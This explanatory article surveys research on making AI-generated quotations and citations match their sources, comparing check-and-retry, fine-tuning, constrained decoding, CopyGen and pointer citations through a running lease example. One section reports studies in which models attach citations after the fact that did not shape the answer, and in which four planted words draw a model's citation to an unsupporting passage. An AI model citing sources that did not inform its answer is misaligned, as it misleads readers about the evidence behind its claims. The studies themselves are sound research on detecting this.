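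A user study in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) suggests that how software presents evidence affects how well people judge it. Some participants checked a claim against a fixed set of sentences that a language model had selected. Others read sentences one at a time, from a list in which a model had put the most useful evidence first, and stopped when they felt able to decide. Participants reached the right verdict 94% of the time with the second method, compared with 74% with the first, and read fewer sentences on average (2.48 instead of 3.85). A single quotation beside an answer is closer to the fixed set, since the reader has no more evidence to read if the quotation isn't enough.

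### Citations attached after the answer

Even when a quotation is relevant and complete, the model may not have taken its answer from it. Thirty days is a common notice period, so a model could write "thirty days" from what it learned in training and then find a sentence in the lease to go with it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, which can look identical but whose source also influenced the statement.

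They also devised a way to catch some unfaithful citations, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026) later refined in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence of its answer with the number of one passage. They then copied four consecutive words from the answer, added them to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited in that answer, and ran the same prompt again.

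In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The four planted words drew the citation away for 14.0% and 14.8% of the claims on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The model ran with greedy decoding, and removing the words restored the original prompt exactly, so they must have caused the change. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

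Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of up to 57% for Command R+, a much larger model from Cohere. That figure isn't comparable, because they counted only answers in which the planted words appeared again. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this filter after finding that the same words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even without planting. Both figures come from models that are now old.

The experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage that doesn't support the claim. They are weaker evidence about where the answer came from, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then attached the wrong citation number. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted words don't change how the model produces its answer. Both teams studied numbered citations, so how often models choose verbatim quotations by matching words remains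 unknown.

If the model writes its claim before the quotation, as GopherCite did, the quotation can't have influenced the claim, though the source passage may have. If the quotation comes first, the model can use it when writing the claim, but the order doesn't prove that it did.

A user can test a single answer by changing the source, a test that follows from one of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation. In a copy of the lease, the user replaces "thirty" with "forty-five" and asks the question again in a new conversation. If the answer becomes forty-five days, the model was using the lease for that number. If it stays at thirty, the original quotation may have been exact, relevant and complete without affecting the answer.

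### Whether readers check

Experiments suggest that many readers treat a citation as a reason to trust the answer rather than to check the source, which makes these problems matter more.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken, invalid or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones.

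In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants ask a chatbot their own questions and rate each answer from 1 to 10. Citations raised trust even when the researchers took the links at random from other people's questions, though random links raised it less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over its number, so they may have noticed that some of the random links led to unrelated websites.

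Participants checked a citation for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, and simply holding the mouse over a citation counted as a check. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. This could mean that checking exposes poor citations or that doubtful people check more, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

A smaller experiment supports this. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students opened or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references on every system, but were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve students can't represent the public, but being told to assess accuracy should have made them more careful than usual.

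People do question answers in conversation. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from public collections of real chats. When the assistant had made a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed the answer in their next message 28.7% of the time. The records don't show whether anyone opened a source, and a user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the system that made the claim. Users often had little else to consult. About 32% of these answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address.

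None of these studies tested showing an exact quotation beside each claim, which takes much less effort to read than a linked page. Readers might check quotations more often than links, or they might trust them more and check them less. If they check them less, a green tick beside a matched quotation could mislead them into thinking the software had confirmed the answer. A note reading "These words appear in clause 14" would be more accurate, because that is all the software checked.

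## Which methods make a quotation match its source?

A quotation is certain to match if the model only identifies a passage and ordinary software copies the words from the document. Software can also check a quotation the model has written and withhold it if the words aren't in the source. Training the model, or controlling which tokens it can choose, makes exact quotations more common but usually doesn't guarantee them. With all these methods, the model can still pick a passage that leaves out something the reader needs.

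### Check the quotation and ask again

A checking system works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes its quotations.
2. A program searches the cited clause for each quotation, using one of the matching rules from the previous section.
3. If a quotation isn't there, the program asks the model for that quotation again.
4. After a set number of failures, the program gives up and shows no quotation.

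With the exact-match rule, no misquotation can reach the reader, but sometimes the reader gets no quotation. The developer then has to decide what to do with the claim. mattyyeung suggests rejecting any answer that doesn't use verified quotations, because otherwise the reader sees a claim without a verified quotation to support it.

Zhang and colleagues checked every quotation in their guideline test but didn't ask the models to try again, so their results give only a rough idea of what retries would achieve. GPT-5.4 misquoted 2.6% of the time. If a second attempt had the same chance of failing, independently of the first, only 0.07% of quotations would fail twice. Under the same assumption, Claude Haiku 4.5, which misquoted 31% of the time, would fail twice on 10% of quotations and three times on 3%. Retrying its bad quotations would also add roughly one request per answer, because it wrote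 about 243 of them in 222 answers.

Those estimates are optimistic, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, especially at temperature 0. The program therefore has to raise the temperature or change the prompt. But if it sends the misquotation back with an error message, the context will contain both "The tenant must" and "The tenant shall", and a model that copies by matching recent words could copy its own error. A new request containing only clause 14 leaves out both the misquotation and the similar sentence in clause 9.

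Checking also favours short quotations. A model that keeps failing on the full tenant sentence can pass by quoting just "thirty days". When Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite by reinforcement learning, they penalised any quotation that didn't match the source, was empty, or was below a minimum length.

A developer can also generate several answers and keep the one with the best evidence. GopherCite wrote up to 64 candidate answers to each question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the one it scored highest. On a set of factual questions, human raters found the first candidate both plausible and supported by its quotation 50.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the chosen one. When the system declined the 30% of questions where its best candidate scored lowest, the figure for the rest rose above 90%. But the second model received only the claim and the quotation,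 not the document, so it could not check whether a quotation had left out an exception.

### Train the model to quote

An early training method, Quote-Tuning, taught models to reproduce text they had seen in training rather than text in the prompt. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question and measured how much of each appeared word for word in Wikipedia. They paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, then trained the model to prefer the high-scoring one.

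The score was the share of an answer's 25-character stretches that occur in Wikipedia. Training raised it from 34.9% to 54.5% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Sampling 32 answers from the original model and keeping the best one achieved most of that gain without any training, reaching 50.4%, but it took much more computation per answer.

This score is a poor measure of whether a quotation is exact. If the lease were the reference text, the tenant sentence with "must" instead of "shall" would still score about 85%, because 83 of its 98 stretches don't overlap the changed word. The score also ignores quotation marks, so a model can score well by using Wikipedia's wording, whether or not it presents the words as a quotation.

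Training on supplied text has produced much larger gains. It raised Qwen3-8B's contract score from 16.31% to 96.45%, as described earlier. That training took about 21 minutes on a single graphics card, at the speed Zhang, Gao and colleagues report. The same kind of training raised the model's article score from 77.2% to 94.5% and its code score from 80.4% to 97.8%.

A few hundred training examples probably didn't teach the model how to copy. Results from CopyGen, a program described below that steers token choice without changing the model, support this view. On random keys, where the whole task is copying, CopyGen raised Qwen3-8B's score to 90.4%, about the same as the 90.0% from training. On contracts it reached only 34.75%, so fixing most of the contract failures seems to require something other than better copying.

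The result is also weaker evidence about other contracts than it appears. The training and test items came from the same collection of company filings and followed the same template, so the model may have learned conventions specific to this benchmark. A law firm that wants its quotations in a different form would probably need its own examples.

Training is an option only for developers who can change the model, either because its files are public or because the provider offers fine-tuning. It also doesn't guarantee that any individual quotation will match its source. The trained Qwen3-8B still failed on five of the 141 contract items, and a reader can't tell which five without checking.

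### Allow only the source's words

Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the model can write next. GopherCite used it in 2022, with a fixed layout that let the software detect when the model was quoting. The model put its claim in angle brackets, the source's title in round brackets and the quotation in square brackets, with percent signs between the parts.

A small program tracked the model's place in this layout. In the claim, it allowed any token. In the title, it allowed only the exact title of a supplied document. In the quotation, it masked the logits of unsuitable tokens so they could not be picked. The model could only continue the stretch it was copying, start a new one elsewhere in the documents, or close the quotation.

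Suppose the model has written "The tenant" inside the square brackets. If the program allows only tokens that continue the current stretch of the lease, the model can't write "must" next, however high its logit, unless "The tenant must" appears somewhere in the lease. GopherCite's looser rule let the model start a new stretch in the middle of a quotation, so it could splice together words from two clauses.

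Even the tighter rule can't prevent truncation. The model has to be free to close the quotation at some point, and if it does so after "leaving", the quotation omits the exception even though every word in it is exact. If the model begins copying clause 9 by mistake, the mask also prevents it from switching to the correct clause.

GopherCite's software didn't fully enforce the constraint. Menick and colleagues describe the software as a prototype and say they still needed the penalty for wrong quotations during reinforcement learning.

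Their early experiments also show that exact quotations can be weak evidence. Before any fine-tuning, they gave the underlying model a few examples and forced its quotations to be exact. Raters found 20.7% of its answers to a set of "explain like I'm five" questions both plausible and supported. When the model wrote only the answer, and a simple program then picked the sentences that shared the most wording with that answer, the figure was 42.1%. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including the number of candidate answers drawn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forcing exact quotations.

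### Why a simple rule failed on contracts

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried a similar mask on their copying benchmark, allowing only tokens consistent with the source. All three of their models got every contract item wrong.

The cause was the required format, which put each clause inside a JSON string. JSON needs field names and curly brackets, which don't appear in the contract. It also represents a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, while the contract starts a new line. A rule that allows only text from the contract therefore blocks characters that a correct answer needs.

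GopherCite avoided part of this problem by applying its mask only inside the quotation. That wouldn't be enough for JSON, because the line breaks fall within the quoted clause. A developer would have to make the mask treat the two ways of writing a line break as equivalent, and do the same for quotation marks and any other characters that JSON changes.

The mask did help with code, raising the average score from 76.9% to 89.4%. On random keys the average was 54.5% with or without it, which is surprising because a mask should stop a model from writing a wrong letter. Zhang, Gao and colleagues argue that such rules are generally weak because they don't identify where the requested passage starts and stops. This explains the results on articles better than those on the keys, where the model had to copy the whole text.

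### CopyGen's three decisions

CopyGen replaces the fixed rule with three small neural networks, which run alongside the language model and learn from examples. Each one handles a separate decision:

1. When to copy. CopyGen finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the answer so far that also appears in the source. If the run is shorter than five tokens, the model carries on as usual. If it is longer, the first network looks at the length of the run and the language model's internal state, and decides whether to start copying.
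2. How far to copy. The second network proposes a number of source tokens to copy next. For Qwen3-8B on articles, the typical (median) proposal was 197 tokens.
3. When to stop. The language model scores the proposed tokens one by one. The third network adjusts each source margin, the lead of the source's token over its strongest rival, by up to 8 in either direction. CopyGen keeps the tokens up to the first one whose adjusted margin isn't positive. The median length it kept was 140 tokens.

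Most of the improvement comes from the adjustment in the third step. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 77.0% to 60.5%, almost exactly what the model scored with no help. Adding the same amount to every margin can't replace it, because that would prevent truncation but increase overrun, as described earlier.

Even so, CopyGen might not prevent the most familiar error in quoting the lease, writing "must" instead of "shall". Only "The tenant" comes before "shall", so at most two tokens match the lease at that point, assuming one token per word, and CopyGen hasn't started to intervene. If the model ranks "must" above "shall", it writes "must". CopyGen can take over once five tokens in a row match again, but the quotation already contains the error.

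The table shows the average exact-match scores for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B.

| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 13.7% | 62.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Simple mask | 0% | 62.5% | 89.4% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| CopyGen | 23.6% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0% | 90.6% | 98.3% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
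| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3% | 90.8% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 95.2% |

CopyGen raised the overall average from 51.9% to 70.3%, but it helped much less with contracts than with articles or random strings. Fine-tuning, by contrast, helped most with contracts. After fine-tuning, adding CopyGen helped mainly with random strings, which fits the idea that training had already taught the models where a passage ends and how to format it.

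CopyGen is also faster than ordinary generation because it can accept a long run of tokens in one step. Average speed rose from 59 tokens per second to 901. The gain was largest on random keys and smallest on code, where the model also had to write an explanation.

CopyGen's networks need suitable training examples. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained them on articles and code but not contracts, Qwen3-8B's contract score stayed at 16.31%. Training on other material carried over better to articles (85.5%) and code (94.8%). Developers also need access to the model's logits and internal state, which rules out most commercial models. Because the adjustments are learned, they can be wrong, so CopyGen can't guarantee that any one quotation will match its source.

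### Let software copy the words

In a pointer citation, the model outputs a location in the source and ordinary software inserts the text from there. The model writes none of the text inside the quotation marks, so it can't swap "shall" for "must".

mattyyeung, the online name of Matt Yeung, described a version of this called deterministic quoting in 2024, while working at the medical-device designer Invetech. The software first divides the documents into pieces, preferably paragraphs, and gives each piece a unique reference. The model sees the pieces with their references and has to include the reference whenever it quotes. The software then looks up the reference and displays the original piece on a blue background. If the reference doesn't exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

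In Yeung's basic version, the model still writes out the whole quotation, as prompted, but the software discards that text and keeps only the reference. Asking for the reference alone would avoid generating the unused text.

Yeung compared this system with an ordinary one on 60 questions, using GPT-4. None of the displayed quotations had altered words, but the design guarantees this. The share of relevant quotations was 92%, compared with 90% for the ordinary system, a difference of about one question. Made-up statements outside the quotations fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven answers to about one if the percentages refer to questions. That is encouraging, but the test is small and Yeung calls the results preliminary.

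References can fail for reasons unrelated to language models. Two documents may both have a "Section 1: Introduction", or the collection may hold an old and a new version of the same lease. If the references don't distinguish them, the software can insert an exact passage from the wrong document.

Displaying whole pieces has a drawback too, since a reader who needs one sentence may get a page. Yeung suggests instead that the model write a quotation and the software find and display the most similar passage in the source. If the model writes "must" where the source has "shall", the reader would still see "shall". Quotations can then be shorter, but the closest match may be the wrong passage, particularly in a lease with nearly identical sentences in clauses 9 and 14.

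### Does the model point to the right sentence?

Numbering every sentence gives the model smaller pieces to choose from. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, put a number before each sentence of a long document and asked models to cite either one sentence or a range, such as sentences 6 to 8. They then measured the choices with a score called citation F1:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Recall (R) measures how well the cited sentences support the answer's statements, with half a point for partial support. Precision (P) is the share of citations that are relevant. If recall is 60% and precision is 90%, F1 is 72%.

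GPT-4o scored 65.6. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 19.7, partly because smaller models often ignored the required format. Zhang, Bai and colleagues then trained two small models, including a version of the same Llama, on 44,600 examples, and these scored 72.0 and 69.2. Their citations were also more precise, with cited passages averaging about 85 to 91 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o.

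These models are now old, but their results show that a quotation can be exact and still be far from adequate evidence. On real users' questions about long documents, the better of the two trained models had a recall of only 62.0%. That figure, from GPT-4o's ratings, may be too low, because people who rated the same answers put recall at 79.6%. One reason for the gap was that the cited sentences often contained words like "he" or "our method", which a reader also couldn't interpret without an earlier sentence.

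Pointing can also distract a model from the question. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to add sentence numbers as it wrote. Adding the numbers after the answer is finished avoids this loss, but the cited sentences may then have had no influence on the answer (see the previous section).

The 2026 guideline test is a more recent measure of how well models choose evidence, although its models copied their quotations instead of pointing to them. Claude Opus 5's quotations were already exact in the main run, so a pointer system couldn't have improved their wording. A system that inserts whole sentences might have helped them support more of the claims, because it can't return the fragments that the guideline prompt encouraged. How much it would help depends on how often the missing evidence is in the same sentence as the quoted fragment, which the test didn't measure.

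### Citations in Claude's programming interface

Developers no longer have to build a pointer system themselves. Willison notes that deterministic quoting takes elaborate prompts and complicated code, and that Anthropic's citations feature handles the difficult parts.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer supplies the documents and turns citations on. Software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, which become the smallest units that Claude can cite. Developers who want larger or smaller units can divide the document themselves. Claude writes its citations in an internal format, and software converts them into the quoted text and its location, which is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF.

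The running costs are low, because the extra instructions and the splitting add only slightly to the input. The feature has several limits, though:

- It can cite only text, so it can't quote a scanned page that has no readable text behind it.
- Developers have to enable citations for all the documents in a request or for none of them.
- If the prompt asks for nothing but JSON, the response may contain few citations or none.

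To avoid the JSON problem, Anthropic suggests having Claude write each item on its own line with a citation, then having the developer's code turn the lines into structured data. Anthropic warns that the interface still doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for every item, and tells developers to check for both. For example, a developer could ask for a lease's notice period, rent and deposit and get an exact quotation for only two of them.

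An earlier version of Anthropic's page described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers". The current version doesn't include that phrase but describes the same basic design. A valid pointer leads to a real place in a supplied document, though it may be the wrong place.

The evidence on whether Claude picks the right passage to cite comes mostly from Anthropic. According to the earlier page, the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotations. A guide with sample code from Anthropic also reports higher recall and precision. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Grounds Claude Outputs with New Seamless Citations Feature* puts the gain in recall at up to 15%. That figure is the best case rather than the typical one, and a company's comparison of its own product is weaker evidence than an independent test.

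### An exact quotation that stops too soon

The size of the units matters because software can insert only what the model points to. Suppose a developer wants short quotations and splits the lease at every comma as well as every full stop. The tenant sentence becomes two units:

| Unit | Text |
|---|---|
| 31 | The tenant shall give the landlord written notice at least thirty days before leaving, |
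| 32 | except where the building is unsafe. |

A tenant asks how much notice to give. The model answers "Thirty days, in writing" and cites unit 31, which answers the question as asked. The software looks up unit 31 and inserts its text. The quotation is real and its location is correct, so any matching program would approve it. But a tenant whose ceiling is falling in would wrongly conclude that they have to give a month's notice.

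If the model had cited units 31 and 32 together, the quotation would have been complete. Splitting the lease only at full stops would also have prevented the incomplete quotation, because the model could not have cited only part of the sentence.

Larger units don't solve this in general. If the landlord's lawyer had put the exception in a separate sentence ("This does not apply where the building is unsafe"), a system that points to sentences could still leave it out. A system that points to whole clauses would include it, but would miss an exception in clause 31 of the lease. Larger units also give the reader more to read, until the quotation is no more useful than a link to the document.

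An interface could reduce the risk by highlighting the cited unit and showing the sentences around it in grey, so that the reader sees the exception even though the model didn't cite it. This requires no extra model output, since the software already has the document. It works only for exceptions close to the cited unit.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it guarantees about the words | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
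|---|---|---|---|
| Check and retry | Every quotation shown is in the source, under the chosen matching rule | Extra requests, and some claims with no quotation | The quotation may be too short or irrelevant |
| Training | Nothing | Examples, and permission to change the model | Every kind of error, but less often |
| Mask that allows only source text | Each copied stretch is in the source | Control over token choice, and difficulty with formats such as JSON | Truncation, the wrong passage, and splices if the model can start a new stretch |
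| CopyGen | Nothing | Examples, and access to the model's internal state | Errors in the opening words, and formats unlike the training examples |
| Pointer citation | The inserted text is the source's own | Dividing and labelling the documents | The wrong passage, or too little of the right one |

Developers can combine these methods. For example, they can train a model to choose sentence numbers better and use software to supply the words. The LongCite models would work this way in a finished product.

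Someone using an ordinary chat app usually can't install any of this, but they can do the software's part by hand. They can ask the assistant for the clause and sentence number instead of a quotation, then read that sentence in the lease. This takes longer than reading a quotation in the reply, but it also lets them see the rest of the clause.
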